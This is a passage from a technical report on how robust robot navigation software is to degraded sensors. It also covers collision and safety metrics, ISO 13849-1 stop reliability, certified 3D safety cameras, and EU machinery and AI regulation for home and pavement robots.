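| VLFM | 50% | 0% | above 25% | 27% | 49% |
| WMNav | 55% | 49% | about 44% | 47% | 51% |
| ETPNav (RxR) | 56% | 53% | 37% | 53% | about 52% |

(Jiang and colleagues don't state the two "about" figures in their text. They follow from each system's average retention of 0.87 and its other three results.)

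VLFM, the system most robust to degraded colour images, failed in every run with noisy depth, so testing it on colour alone would not have revealed this weakness. L3MVN's success rate fell from 50% to 2% with noisy depth, although blacked-out colour frames hadn't affected it at all. Both systems use depth to map which parts of the floor are free, and Jiang and colleagues say that corrupted depth warps such maps. Random errors probably scatter false obstacles over the map until the planner can't find a way through, though we can't confirm this from the success rates alone.

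### Does it matter how a system uses depth?

Jiang and colleagues conclude that a robot's robustness depends on how its software combines depth with colour, and that adding a depth sensor isn't enough. They compare ETPNav, which chooses waypoints from depth alone, with WMNav, which reasons over colour images and uses depth only to locate things. Both retained 0.87 of their success rate, but ETPNav took longer routes, so it retained 0.79 of its SPL (success weighted by path length) against WMNav's 0.86.

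The first half of that conclusion is well supported, since L3MVN and VLFM use depth and failed because of it. The second half is plausible, but it rests on four systems that differ in much more than their use of depth. For example, ETPNav follows instructions, while WMNav searches for objects.

ETPNav's results count against the idea that relying heavily on depth is the main weakness. ETPNav picks its waypoints from depth alone, yet it lost only 3 points on RxR under noise. Both systems that withstood the noise take in a panorama of their surroundings, which might explain their resilience just as well.

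ETPNav's retention under bad depth also varied between tests, from 0.87 on RxR at severity 0.5 to 0.62 on R2R at severity 0.6. The system used depth the same way in both tests, yet the gap of 0.25 is more than three times the 0.07 on which the comparison with WMNav depends. A better experiment would change only how one system uses depth in its decisions and repeat the same runs.

### Other benchmarks

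Other tests published in 2026 also show that current systems are fragile, but the size of the effect varies. *FlowDec* (Zhang and Chen, 2026) tested NaVid with twelve colour corruptions. Its success rate on R2R fell from 41.4% to 21.4% with random noise and to 17.3% with simulated fog. Blocking out light caused a smaller drop, to 29.8%. This fits NavTrust's finding that low light is much worse for colour-only systems when the picture is also noisy.

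The two teams' averages agree less closely. Zhang and Chen's results give NaVid a retention of about 0.62 on R2R and 0.77 on RxR, while Jiang and colleagues' figure for NaVid on RxR is 0.62. The two RxR scores differ by 0.15, probably because the teams chose different corruptions at different strengths, so a retention score means little without a list of the corruptions and strengths tested.

Even a single named corruption varies enormously. These are the results for motion blur:

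| System and test | Measure | Clean | Blurred | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RobustNav's colour-only robot, coordinates | success rate | 98.8% | 95.7% | 0.97 |
| NaVid, RxR | success rate | 45.7% | 42.3% | 0.93 |
| NaVid, R2R | success rate | 41.4% | 26.6% | 0.64 |
| StreamVLN | success rate | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0.62 |
| JanusVLN | SPL | 56.8% | 4.2% | 0.07 |

The last two rows come from *What Limits Vision-and-Language Navigation?* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2026), which tested two systems that follow instructions. Some of the spread reflects real differences between systems and tasks. For example, RobustNav's robot also had a simulated satellite receiver and compass, so it always knew the direction of its goal. But the testers also chose their own strength of blur, and a severity of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 can't be compared with the example robot's 21 pixels of blur in a fast turn.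 Until benchmarks give severity in pixels of blur, light levels or centimetres of depth error, nobody can tell whether conditions in a particular building are milder or harsher than those in the test.

Wang and colleagues also tested a swaying camera, which NavTrust leaves out. Swaying cut StreamVLN's success rate from 57.0% to 20.1%, a larger drop than motion blur caused. Changes in lighting or camera height typically reduced success by around 10%. The swaying result matters most for legged robots, whose cameras move with every step.

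The share of bad images also matters. Many recent systems store earlier images and use them to track their progress through an instruction. In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on* (2026), a system called CorrectNav succeeded in 56% of runs when its stored images were clean, 50% when half were blurred and 36% when nine-tenths were. A few bad frames may therefore do little harm, but a lasting smear on the lens could do a lot.

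### Remedies

Jiang and colleagues tried three ways of making ETPNav more robust, all on R2R. The first was training it on corrupted images and depth readings. They either picked a new corruption for each frame or kept the same one for a whole run, and in one version the corruptions that ETPNav handled worst appeared more often. The second was distillation, in which a system already trained on corrupted data guides the training of another. The third was adding adapters, small sets of new parameters trained to correct the sensor data while the original network stays unchanged.

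| Remedy | Retention, bad colour | Retention, bad depth |
|---|---|---|
| Training, new corruption each frame | 0.89 | 0.67 |
| Training, one corruption per run | 0.92 | 0.72 |
| Training, more of the worst corruptions | 0.93 | 0.73 |
| Training, one per run, stronger corruption | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| Distillation | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Adapters | 0.33 | 0.89 |

Without any remedy, ETPNav's retention under bad depth was 0.62. Every remedy improved on that, and adapters helped most. But the adapters badly hurt its performance with bad colour images, where success fell from about 65% in clean runs to between 14% and 30%, depending on the corruption. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to a mismatch between the adapters and the network that processes colour. Distillation looks like the best compromise, since it did well with both bad depth and bad colour.

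Results again varied widely around the averages. With missing depth data, the corruption that imitates glass, ETPNav succeeded in 66% of runs after distillation but only 25% after training with one corruption per run. With depth noise, distillation did worse, at 42% compared with 59%. The choice of remedy should therefore depend on the building. An operator whose robots often pass glass doors has good reason to prefer distillation.

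The version that concentrated on ETPNav's worst corruptions chose them from its earlier test results, so its score is little evidence of how well it would handle corruptions that nobody thought to include. Chattopadhyay and colleagues had recommended keeping the test corruptions out of training for this reason. When they trained their own robot on images that were only cropped, shifted or recoloured, success with a narrow field of view rose from 42.5% to 71.7%, but success with spatter fell from 33.6% to 23.9%.

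Another approach is to repair the image before the navigation software uses it. Zhang and Chen's FlowDec does this, and for the six most damaging corruptions it raised NaVid's average success rate on R2R by a quarter, which works out to a rise from roughly 22% to 27%. That is still far below the 41.4% NaVid achieves with clean images. The repair takes 173 milliseconds per step, during which a robot moving at 1 m/s travels 17 cm. Repair can also make navigation worse. SCUNet, a general-purpose tool for removing noise, reduced NaVid's success rate on low-contrast images from 20.6% to zero.

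Wang and colleagues built StereoNav, a navigation system that learns to estimate depth from two camera views. Under the strongest motion blur, it lost 8.2% of its performance, compared with 38.1% for StreamVLN. The comparison somewhat favors StereoNav because it also receives the approximate position of its goal, marked on the image.

### What the scores mean for safety

L3MVN succeeded in 50% of runs with clean depth, and in 2%, 25%, 34% and 51% of runs under the four depth corruptions. Its retention, the average of each corrupted result divided by the clean one, is therefore (0.04 + 0.50 + 0.68 + 1.02) / 4 = 0.56. A robot with the same clean result that succeeded in 28% of runs under every corruption would have the same score. The average therefore hides that L3MVN almost always fails with noisy depth (2%) but does as well with coarse distances (51%) as with clean depth. It also gives each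 corruption equal weight, however often the robot encounters it. Anyone judging safety needs the worst result and an estimate of how often those conditions occur.

A larger problem is that success rates don't measure collisions. *Successful but Unsafe* (Pham, Luong and Le, 2026) measured contacts in six instruction-following systems, all with clean sensors. On R2R, between 38.5% and 56.8% of successful runs included contact with an obstacle. The system with the highest success rate, OmniNav, also had the highest share of successes with contact. For ETPNav, the share was 40.2% on R2R and 78.3% on the longer routes of RxR. The first contact typically came between a third and halfway through the run, so collisions did not happen only on the final approach.

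Such contacts can have almost no effect in the simulator, because a robot that drives into a wall usually slides along it and carries on. When Pham and colleagues switched sliding off, so that a blocked robot stayed where it was, success on R2R fell by 11.7 to 36.1 points. ETPNav's success on RxR dropped from 58.0% to 23.4%, a larger loss than any depth corruption in NavTrust caused it on RxR. Only three of the papers that Pham and colleagues surveyed state whether sliding was on, so sliding may account for part of many published success rates.

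Counting contacts is a limited improvement. Pham and colleagues' measure records when an obstacle cuts short a forward move, but not the force or speed of the contact, and their simulated homes contain no moving people. At half speed the example robot has only a quarter of its full-speed kinetic energy, yet hitting a wall at either speed would count the same. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), a survey, makes the same criticism of collision rates in general and notes that SPL was never meant as a safety measure. SPL can even favour the wrong behaviour, because a robot that swings wide around a toddler takes a longer route and scores lower than one that brushes past.

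Bae, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Obstacle-Conditioned Safety in Household Robot Navigation*, tested whether robots take more care around some obstacles than others. They built 625 scenarios in simulated kitchens and changed the obstacle but not the route, so a robot might pass a baby in one run and a bin in the next. Systems that turn images and instructions directly into movements avoided collisions in only 40.6% to 57.8% of their successful runs. Systems that wrote a small program with explicit clearances and speeds did so in 94.9% to 99.5%, but even the best of these adjusted its distance and speed inconsistently.

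The driving program was part of the reason. One language model chose sensible clearances and speeds when Bae and colleagues asked it for only those numbers. When it also had to write the program, it chose worse numbers, and the reduced speed never took effect in any run. The program applied that speed only within a zone around the obstacle, and the robot's planned route always stayed outside the zone. An inspector could therefore have read the program, found a speed limit for passing a child, and wrongly expected the robot to slow down.

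Success rates also penalise caution. Suppose the example robot attempts 100 deliveries with a smeared lens. With one version of its software, it completes 40 and in the other 60 pulls over and calls for help without hitting anything. With another version, it completes 90 but hits something in 35 of those. The second version has more than twice the success rate, but the first is safer. VLFM's 0% success rate under depth noise is similarly ambiguous, because the robot may have stood still, circled harmlessly or driven into furniture.

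Reporting the outcomes separately would help. *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling* (2025) gives separate rates for successes, collisions and timeouts, so a robot that runs out of time isn't counted the same as one that hits somebody. *Rethinking the Embodied Gap in Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2025) adds rates for falling over and getting stuck, and defines stuck as moving less than 20 cm and turning less than 15 degrees in 50 steps. The results also need to include where the robot was, since standing still is not safe everywhere.

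Of these tests, RobustNav comes closest to measuring how degraded sensors affect collisions, but it only counts failed moves. Pham et al. and Bae et al. examine contact more closely, but with clean sensors. A safety test would corrupt the sensors, switch off sliding, and record what the robot hit, how fast it was going and where it stopped.

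## Can a camera be trusted to stop the robot?

A camera that is good enough to steer by may still be too unreliable to stop the robot. Engineers who build machines treat stopping as a separate problem. They grade each safety function by how often it is allowed to fail, which is called functional safety. They also test separately whether the sensor detects a person. At least one 3D camera now has a grade for stopping a machine, but its maker permits it only on indoor industrial sites where everyone present is an instructed adult, which rules out homes, shops and pavements.

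### How reliable does the stop have to be?

ISO 13849-1, a standard for the parts of a machine's control system that prevent injury, has five performance levels, from a (the least demanding) to e. To find the level a function needs, the designer pictures the machine without any protection and answers three questions, which DGUV's *IFA Report 2/2017e*, a guide from Germany's statutory accident insurers, explains. How severe could the injury be? How often, or for how long, are people exposed to the hazard? Could they still avoid it, for instance because the machine moves slowly? Each question has two possible answers, so there are eight combinations:

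| Injury | Exposure | Can people avoid it? | Required level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slight | Rare or brief | Yes | a |
| Slight | Rare or brief | Hardly | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Yes | b |
| Slight | Frequent or long | Hardly | c |
| Serious | Rare or brief | Yes | c |
| Serious | Rare or brief | Hardly | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Yes | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Hardly | e |

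Take the example robot, with its 30 kg and its top speed of 1 m/s. Among healthy warehouse staff, a bump would probably leave a bruise. The staff are near the robot all day but can step aside, so the stop function needs level b. In a hospital corridor the same bump could break a frail patient's hip, and the patient may be unable to move in time. That calls for level e. Nothing about the robot has changed between the two buildings. (Since 2015 designers have also been able to consider how likely the hazardous event is, and some product standards fix a level directly.)

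Slowing the robot down may be better than building a level e stop. DGUV prioritizes removing a hazard through design over guarding against it. At 0.3 m/s, the example robot would carry 1.35 joules of kinetic energy instead of 15 and would stop in about 11 cm.

Each level permits a range of dangerous failures per hour, meaning failures that leave the function unable to act when someone needs it. The last column applies those rates to a fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 2,000 hours a year:

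| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | Failures per year in the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 20 to 200 |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 6 to 20 |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 to 6 |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 0.2 to 2 |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 0.02 to 0.2 |

Level d therefore allows between one dangerous failure in ten million hours and one in a million hours. A dangerous failure can cause an accident only if somebody is in the robot's way before the operator finds the fault. Failures that only stop the robot unnecessarily do not count.

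### Self-tests, second channels and common causes

Suppose the sensor and electronics behind a stop fail dangerously, on average, once in 30 years of continuous running. A year has 8,760 hours, so the rate is 1 / (30 × 8,760), or 3.8 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, which is only level b.

Self-diagnosis can improve on this. If a self-test catches 90% of the dangerous failures and halts the robot before anyone gets hurt, the remaining 10% amount to 3.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which falls within level d. SICK's *safeVisionary2* (2024), the manual for a 3D safety camera, describes one such test. About four times a second, the camera switches each of its stop outputs off for up to 300 microseconds and checks that the voltage disappears, which would reveal an output stuck in the "all clear" position.

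The other method is redundancy. Suppose the robot has two separate channels, either of which can stop it, and a daily check finds any failure. The stopping function is then lost only if both channels fail between checks, which happens at a rate of roughly (3.8 × 10⁻⁶)² × 24, or 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, far below the limit for level e.

But this assumes that the channels fail independently. If just 2% of failures disable both at once, these common-cause failures occur at 0.02 × 3.8 × 10⁻⁶, or 7.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is about 200 times as often as independent failures happen to coincide, so common causes account for almost all the remaining risk. DGUV's examples are contamination, overheating and short circuits. Designers who rely on self-tests or a second channel have to show that they have taken precautions by scoring at least 65 of the 100 points available on a list of eight typical measures.

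ISO 13849-1 sorts safety system designs into categories. Categories B and 1 depend on good components, and Category 2 adds regular self-tests. In Category 3, no single fault may disable the safety function, and Category 4 extends this to faults that accumulate undetected. Whichever category the designer chooses, the performance level applies to the whole chain from sensor to brakes. For example, if the dangerous failure rates per hour are 8 × 10⁻⁷ for the camera, 1 × 10⁻⁷ for the controller and 5 × 10⁻⁷ for the braking system, the total is 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. The camera and the brakes would each fit level d on their failure rates alone, but the whole chain only reaches level c.

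### What the rate leaves out

These calculations all start with something breaking. For systematic faults, which are design mistakes such as software bugs, ISO 13849-1 instead requires measures to avoid and control them, and these get stricter at higher levels.

A camera that fails to detect a child in dim light may have a performance limitation without having a fault of either kind. Some engineers would call this limitation a systematic design fault, but following a careful software process does not reveal how often such failures happen.

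A working camera could fail to detect a person far more often than it breaks down. Suppose the example robot passes 20 people an hour and its camera, with no fault, misses one person in 10,000. That is 0.002 misses per hour, or 2,000 times the highest rate of dangerous failures that level d permits. Most of these misses would do no harm because people usually step aside. Still, limiting misses to one per million hours would require the camera to miss no more than one person in 20 million.

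DGUV says that safety functions reduce risk only if designers define them correctly. "Stop when the software recognises a person" and "stop when anything enters this space" could have the same performance level but differ greatly in how well they protect a crouching child.

### Black cylinders for people

Testers check whether a sensor detects people by putting standard objects in front of it. *Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck et al., 2026) summarises the main standards for these tests.

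IEC 61496-3 covers optical protective devices such as safety laser scanners and multi-layer lidars. Its test pieces are cylinders and cones that represent whole bodies, lower limbs or other body parts. Testers cover them in a black material that reflects 1.8% of the light (like black corduroy trousers), a white one that reflects 80% to 90%, and a retroreflective one that sends light straight back to its source (like the strips on a safety vest). They use the black material to check whether the sensor still receives enough light, and the retroreflective one to check whether it copes with too much.

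ISO 3691-4, for driverless industrial trucks, specifies two test cylinders that reflect 2% to 6% of light, one representing a standing person and the other a person lying down. IEC 63327, for commercial floor-cleaning machines, also uses a black cylinder, and it at least notes that these machines work around crowds.

These objects suit the sensors they were designed to test. A dark surface is among the hardest cases for a laser scanner, but a stereo camera without a projector has different difficulties. It may easily measure a black cylinder against a white wall in a well-lit hall but fail to detect a child in a grey jumper at dusk. Passing the cylinder test is therefore much stronger evidence for a scanner than for a stereo camera, unless the testers also vary the light and the background.

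IEC TS 62998-1, a technical specification from 2019, can be used for sensors that do not fit the older standards. The maker states what the sensor must detect and in which surroundings, rather than relying on one fixed set of objects, and then has to show by analysis and tests how dependably the sensor does so. Memmesheimer and colleagues note that the specification is one of the few documents that give guidance on children, whereas most industrial test methods cover only working adults. The drawback of letting makers state the conditions is that a maker who leaves out dusk doesn't have to test for it.

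### A German park robot

Between 2023 and 2025, Memmesheimer and colleagues carried out an unusually broad assessment of three commercial robots, with results published in September 2026. The robots were an Angsa litter collector for parks, an Adlatus sweeper in a pedestrian underpass at Ulm's main station, and a Pepper humanoid in a public library. The panel included roboticists, psychologists and economists, with experts from an official safety institution in charge of the safety tests. It planned three phases: agreeing on criteria, testing under controlled conditions, and testing in public.

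The park robot is about waist-high and searches lawns for cigarette butts and bottle caps. It detects people with an RGB-D camera and a bumper, but only the bumper is part of a safety function. The panel tested the camera as though a safety function depended on it, because they expected this to show the difficulties of public places.

No existing test pieces suited a park, so the panel made its own:

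| Test piece | Shape | Surface |
|---|---|---|
| Standing five-year-old | 1 m tall, 12 cm across, narrowing to 4.5 cm at the ground | Molleton or denim |
| Squatting five-year-old | 50 cm tall, 30 cm across | Molleton or denim |
| Hiking pole | 125 cm long, 2 cm across | Molleton or denim |
| Leg of a charcoal grill | 55 cm long, 1.1 cm across | Chrome |

Molleton is a soft cloth that reflects little light, while denim reflects more and is common in parks. The hiking pole and the grill leg represent indirect harm. A robot that pushes the pole aside may make the person leaning on it fall, and one that knocks over a grill may scatter hot embers. The grill leg is so thin and shiny that even safety laser scanners have trouble detecting it.

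The controlled test took place in Stuttgart in November 2024, on 56 square metres of synthetic lawn laid over concrete. The camera detected the objects "in most instances", but a photograph of the tests shows it failing to detect the grill leg. Memmesheimer and colleagues don't give the number of attempts or misses, so "most" could mean 90% or 60%. From a metre away, the grill leg would appear 7 pixels wide to the example robot's camera, and the hiking pole 13 pixels wide. That should be enough to register in the picture, so the chrome surface may have contributed to the miss as much as the leg's thinness, for the same reasons that chrome table legs are difficult to detect.

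Because the camera had no safety rating, the panel examined the bumper more closely. The panel drove the robot, at a target speed of 0.3 m/s, into four force-measuring devices that compress like human tissue. Testers use the same kind of device on automatic doors and on industrial robot arms that work beside people. The four devices differ in stiffness, so the measurements show how the peak force and the distance the robot pushes into the body depend on which part of the body it hits.

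The most useful result was that under remote control the robot went faster than 0.3 m/s and the impact exceeded the acceptable force. A speed limit that applies only in autonomous mode therefore gave no protection under remote control, which operators turn to when the software needs help, as Starship's staff did after the Tallinn collision.

The park robot and the sweeper in Ulm both passed their emergency-stop tests. The sweeper, which has a certified laser scanner instead of a camera and bumper, also stopped for the IEC 63327 cylinder and at the edge of a staircase. These tests were purely functional, and the panel did not calculate a performance level. The panel could test little on Pepper because it stayed attached to its charging station throughout.

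Safety testing then ended, although the plan had included safety validation during the public trials and the rest of the assessment continued. Memmesheimer and colleagues give two explanations. They write in their results that the panel considered the safety tests finished because the robots had not changed, and in their discussion that testing safety in real scenarios was out of scope.

The first explanation is weak because moving from a synthetic lawn to a public park changes the light, the ground and the people, and those changes are the reason for testing in public. The robots may also have changed, since Memmesheimer and colleagues describe them as continuously developed and acknowledge that nobody systematically recorded the software versions. The second explanation is more convincing because nobody wants to stage near-collisions with real five-year-olds, and the panel had only one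 day at each site.

Other parts of the assessment also provided some evidence about safety. In Munich in May 2025, the park robot missed litter mostly because it steered around people, which is encouraging. In Stuttgart, the experts judging how the robot interacted with people saw it make fast, wide turns that forced bystanders to move away quickly. Neither observation included a count. The study's main contribution to safety is its set of test pieces, which other testers can copy, rather than an estimate of how well an RGB-D camera protects people.

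### 3D cameras with a safety rating

The safeVisionary2, which the German sensor maker SICK advertises as the first 3D time-of-flight camera certified to level c, shows how much a rated camera can promise. These are the main figures from its manual:

| Property | Specification |
|---|---|
| Performance level | c |
| Structure | Category 2 |
| Dangerous failures | 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour |
| Range for detecting a leg | 2 m |
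| Range for detecting a whole body | 2 m, or 4 m in an extended mode |
| Response time at the default setting | 89 milliseconds |
| Darkest surface it must detect | 4% reflectivity |
| Ambient light | 3,000 lux |

The camera can count for level c at most because it is a Type 2 device under the IEC 61496 series, although the failure rate alone would suit level d.

The camera protects people without having to recognise them, a task in which learned software makes many of its mistakes. The engineer who installs the camera defines a region of space called the protective field, and the camera switches off its safety outputs as soon as it detects any object there. A cardboard box stops the machine just as a child would, so the machine is available somewhat less of the time.

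The 2 m range for detecting a leg would be just enough for the example robot. The robot needs 0.55 m to stop, and SICK requires an extra 0.065 m for measurement tolerance. Someone walking towards the robot at 1.6 m/s would cover another 1.28 m in the 0.8 seconds the robot takes to stop, which brings the total to about 1.9 m.

The bigger obstacle is where the camera may be used. SICK limits it to industrial environments, which it defines as areas closed to the public where only instructed adults are present. It rules out outdoor use and warns that the camera does not detect transparent objects, so the glass door from earlier remains a problem. It also advises against direct sunlight in the detection zone. Bright sunlight outdoors can reach 100,000 lux, more than 30 times the specified limit.

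Dark clothing is a less obvious limit. The camera needs a reflectance of at least 4%, more than double the 1.8% of the black material in IEC 61496-3. It may well detect someone in black corduroy, but SICK doesn't guarantee it. The camera does monitor its own window for dirt. It tolerates an even film that blocks up to 20% of the light, and if the window is heavily contaminated, it reports an error and switches off all its safety outputs.

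SICK also promotes the camera for mobile service robots in unstructured surroundings. That use is consistent with the manual in a closed factory, but would contradict it in a hospital corridor with visitors.

Sensory Robotics (2026) announced the SR-1, a UL-certified system that uses 3D time-of-flight sensing to slow or stop an industrial robot when somebody approaches. It monitors the space around an existing machine, whereas a delivery robot has to carry its sensors through changing spaces. The trade magazine Motion and Mechatronics reports that Sonair's ADAR, a 3D ultrasonic sensor, meets level d, has a dangerous failure rate below 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour and is certified by the assessment company exida. ADAR is not a camera, but it could complement one well at glass doors.

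A RealSense executive also told Robotics & Automation News (2025) of a push towards higher safety certifications. In June 2026 the company announced the D585 Pro through Business Wire. It runs person detection on the camera itself, though the feature is still in beta. This saves time and computing power, but a safety rating would also need evidence about failures and missed people.

### Should learned software be part of the stop?

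A neural network's behaviour comes from training data instead of written rules, so the existence of a rated camera with a protective field doesn't show whether a neural network could ever do the same job.

Those who want to let a camera stop the robot can point to work on common rules. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), known as TR 5469, covers the use of AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that guard AI-controlled equipment, and AI as a tool for developing safety functions. As a technical report, it describes methods but does not set requirements that a product could pass or fail.

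Its intended successor, TS 22440, is meant to go further, and its first part is titled "Requirements". ISO/IEC registered the project in May 2024. Voting on the committee draft of the third part, which contains examples of application, closed on 11 April 2026, according to the Serbian standards institute. The drafts cover AI inside safety functions, so the standards bodies have not ruled it out. But until they agree on final requirements, a maker will have to persuade its assessor that the chosen method is good enough.

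The practical argument for this route is that a robot limited to bumpers and simple protective fields has to drive slowly or stop for every plastic bag. A robot whose software could tell a child from a bag could keep a wide distance from the child and drive past the bag.

The opposite position is that learned perception should stay outside the safety function and something simpler should guard the robot. The park robot works this way. It uses a camera to steer around people, and a bumper protects them if the steering fails. The main argument for this approach is that a network's errors, unlike wear in a relay, cluster in particular scenes and can affect every robot in the fleet at once. A software update can also remove some errors while adding others, so test results from last year's version may be weak evidence about this year's. If a simple device can always stop the robot, nobody has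 to quantify those errors.

The learned software can still help by requesting an earlier stop or a lower speed, provided it can never cancel a stop that the simple device has ordered. Its false alarms then delay the robot, and its misses leave the robot no worse protected than it would be without the software. But the designer must not choose a less reliable device on the assumption that the software will usually catch the problem first.

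For direct collisions indoors, keeping the network out of the safety function looks like the better choice today. The robot's speed is then limited by the device that triggers the stop. A bumper may be enough at 0.3 m/s, but not at 1 m/s, because the example robot could travel another 55 cm after contact. A faster robot needs a sensor rated for the place where it works, and the safeVisionary2 is not rated for places open to the public.

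The red light in Tallinn is a harder case because a protective field that reaches 2 m ahead cannot detect the state of a traffic signal, and a bus at city speed crosses those 2 m in a fraction of a second. Reading the light is itself a safety function at such a crossing, so a network that reads it is part of the safety system. The operator can avoid relying on the network for safety by having a person approve each crossing, fitting signals that transmit their state to the robot, or choosing routes without such crossings.

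## Which laws and standards apply to a home or street robot?

In most cases, the company that makes a robot also decides whether it is safe enough to sell. Authorities intervene beforehand mainly when the robot will use public pavements, and even then their rules tend to cover its size, speed and behaviour rather than what its sensors can detect.

| Place | Robot for the home | Robot for the pavement |
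|---|---|---|
| European Union | The maker declares that it meets EU law; an outside body assesses it only in listed cases | The same, plus national traffic law |
| United States | No federal approval before sale | State law sets conditions, and a city may require a permit |
| Japan | No approval specific to robots | The operator notifies the prefecture's public safety commission |

### The EU's Machinery Regulation

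The main European product law for these robots is *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, which replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, corrected from 14 January in the original text. The consultancy IBF Solutions lists this and several other date corrections. Some sources still give the old date, such as Cyprus News Agency's *Από αρχές 2027 σε εφαρμογή ο νέος Κανονισμός ΕΕ για τα μηχανήματα* (2026). Machines placed on the market under the old directive before 20 January 2027 can stay on sale.

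The regulation excludes household appliances for domestic use if EU law on low-voltage or radio equipment covers them. The maker of a robot vacuum cleaner, for example, has to meet the safety requirements of those laws instead. A robot that carries trays through a hospital or parcels along a pavement normally counts as machinery.

For most machinery, the maker assesses the risks, designs the machine to meet the regulation's safety requirements, compiles the evidence, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. No official examines the robot first, though inspectors can demand this evidence later.

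The regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine either to work in an enclosed, protected area or to carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles nearby. The machine's control system must also withstand external influences, which an inspector could take to include low sun and a greasy lens. The regulation does not set a detection rate or describe a test.

### When an outside body must assess the robot

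Annex I of the regulation lists the machinery that may need outside assessment. The assessment of Part A products must always involve a notified body, which is an independent assessor designated by a member state. The maker of a Part B product can do the assessment itself if it follows a harmonised standard that covers the relevant safety requirements. A harmonised standard is one that the EU has formally recognised, so a product built to it counts as meeting the law.

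Part A has only six categories, including vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated tools, according to the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products*. The two relevant here are safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", and machinery with such systems built in.

It isn't clear whether "self-evolving" includes a neural network that stopped learning before the robot left the factory. Cristal Standards (2025) argues that it does, because the network evolved during training and the effects appear in operation. In *UK Machinery Legislation* (2026), the law firm Gowling WLG similarly expects any machinery that uses machine learning for safety functions to need a notified body. But the article also says these machines must stay within set limits however their behaviour evolves during operation, a rule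 that makes most sense for software that is still learning.

The wording seems to favour the narrower reading, since a network with fixed parameters no longer evolves. A cautious maker would still plan for the broader reading, because if it wrongly relied on the narrower one, its robots would be on the market without a legally required assessment.

Either way, the rule applies only to learned software that performs a safety function. A maker who has a bumper trigger the stop and uses the network only for steering therefore avoids compulsory outside assessment. This design also seemed safer for direct collisions in the discussion of camera-based stops, so the law gives makers a sensible incentive. But no outsider then has to examine the steering software, which keeps the robot away from people nearly all the time.

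### The AI Act after the Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, places its heaviest duties on "high-risk" systems and would have applied those duties directly to machinery. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed this when it entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved machinery to Section B of the AI Act's Annex I, where most of the act's provisions don't apply directly. The European Commission must instead add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

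EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) gives a vision system that detects humans as an example of the overlap between the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation that lawmakers wanted to remove. The system's maker might otherwise have needed a separate assessment under each law.

An AI system in a machine is high-risk only if it is a safety component and the machine is of a type listed for outside assessment. It remains high-risk even if the maker can avoid the outside assessment by following harmonised standards. The Omnibus defines a safety component as one whose purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or one whose failure or malfunction endangers them. According to a recital, which explains the law but doesn't create duties, the provider determines the purpose, and software meant only for automation or convenience does not perform a safety function.

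A company could therefore describe software that reads traffic lights as automation. The second half of the definition might still apply, because a misread light can put people in front of a bus. Lawyers could then argue over whether a working network that misjudges a scene has "failed", since the error is a performance limitation rather than a fault. The argument may never arise if the robot is not on the list in Annex I. A British government memorandum in the Department for the Economy's *Published Replacement EU Act Assessment of Impact* (2026) states that products not on that list are outside the high-risk definition.

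This is how the rules would probably apply to three versions of the example robot:

| Version | Outside assessment from January 2027 | AI requirements by August 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| A bumper stops the robot and a network only steers it | Not required | Not required |
| A network that no longer learns can stop the robot | Depends on the meaning of "self-evolving" | Depends on the same question |
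| A network that learns during operation can stop the robot | Required | Required |

Relatively few machines are likely to meet the high-risk threshold at present, according to the memorandum. For those that do, the new requirements must reflect the AI Act's rules on matters such as risk management, training data, documentation, human oversight, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. They must also reflect its article on robustness, which requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults or inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings. This is the closest these EU laws come to requiring machines to cope with degraded sensors. But "as resilient as possible" gives no pass-or-fail criterion, so much will depend on how the Commission and the standards bodies define it.

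Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, makers of high-risk systems can rely on harmonised standards written for the AI Act. The Omnibus also lets member states permit trials of these systems in real-world conditions, provided they first adopt detailed rules for the trials and notify the Commission.

### ISO 13482

Standards can supply the detail that the law leaves out. The closest to this subject is ISO 13482, whose 2014 edition is titled "Safety requirements for personal care robots" (project entry *Robotics*, from the German standards institute DIN). That edition covers mobile servant robots, robots that physically assist a person and robots that carry people.

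The revision extends to service robots in general, both personal and professional. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots* (2024), the draft that national bodies voted on, drops the clauses on robots that carry people and adds material on cybersecurity and on robots that use lifts. ISO registered a final draft in July 2025 and still listed it in the approval phase in June 2026. The 2014 edition remains the current standard until ISO publishes the new one.

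The draft's exclusions leave some familiar machines without cover:

- Cleaning robots and lawn mowers have their own standards, so the sweeper in Ulm's underpass would not come under this one.
- Driverless industrial trucks and certain autonomous cargo transporters also have separate standards.
- Robots faster than 20 km/h are out of scope.
- The draft contains no requirements for taking part in road traffic.

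The last of these matters most for pavement robots, because the standard for collisions with pedestrians does not cover crossing a road against a red light.

For functional safety, the draft follows the approach of ISO 13849-1, which defines the performance levels. A binding annex in the draft sets the required performance for safety functions, and the designer can also work out a level from how severe the harm would be, how likely it is and whether people can avoid it. Separate clauses cover stopping, speed control and force control.

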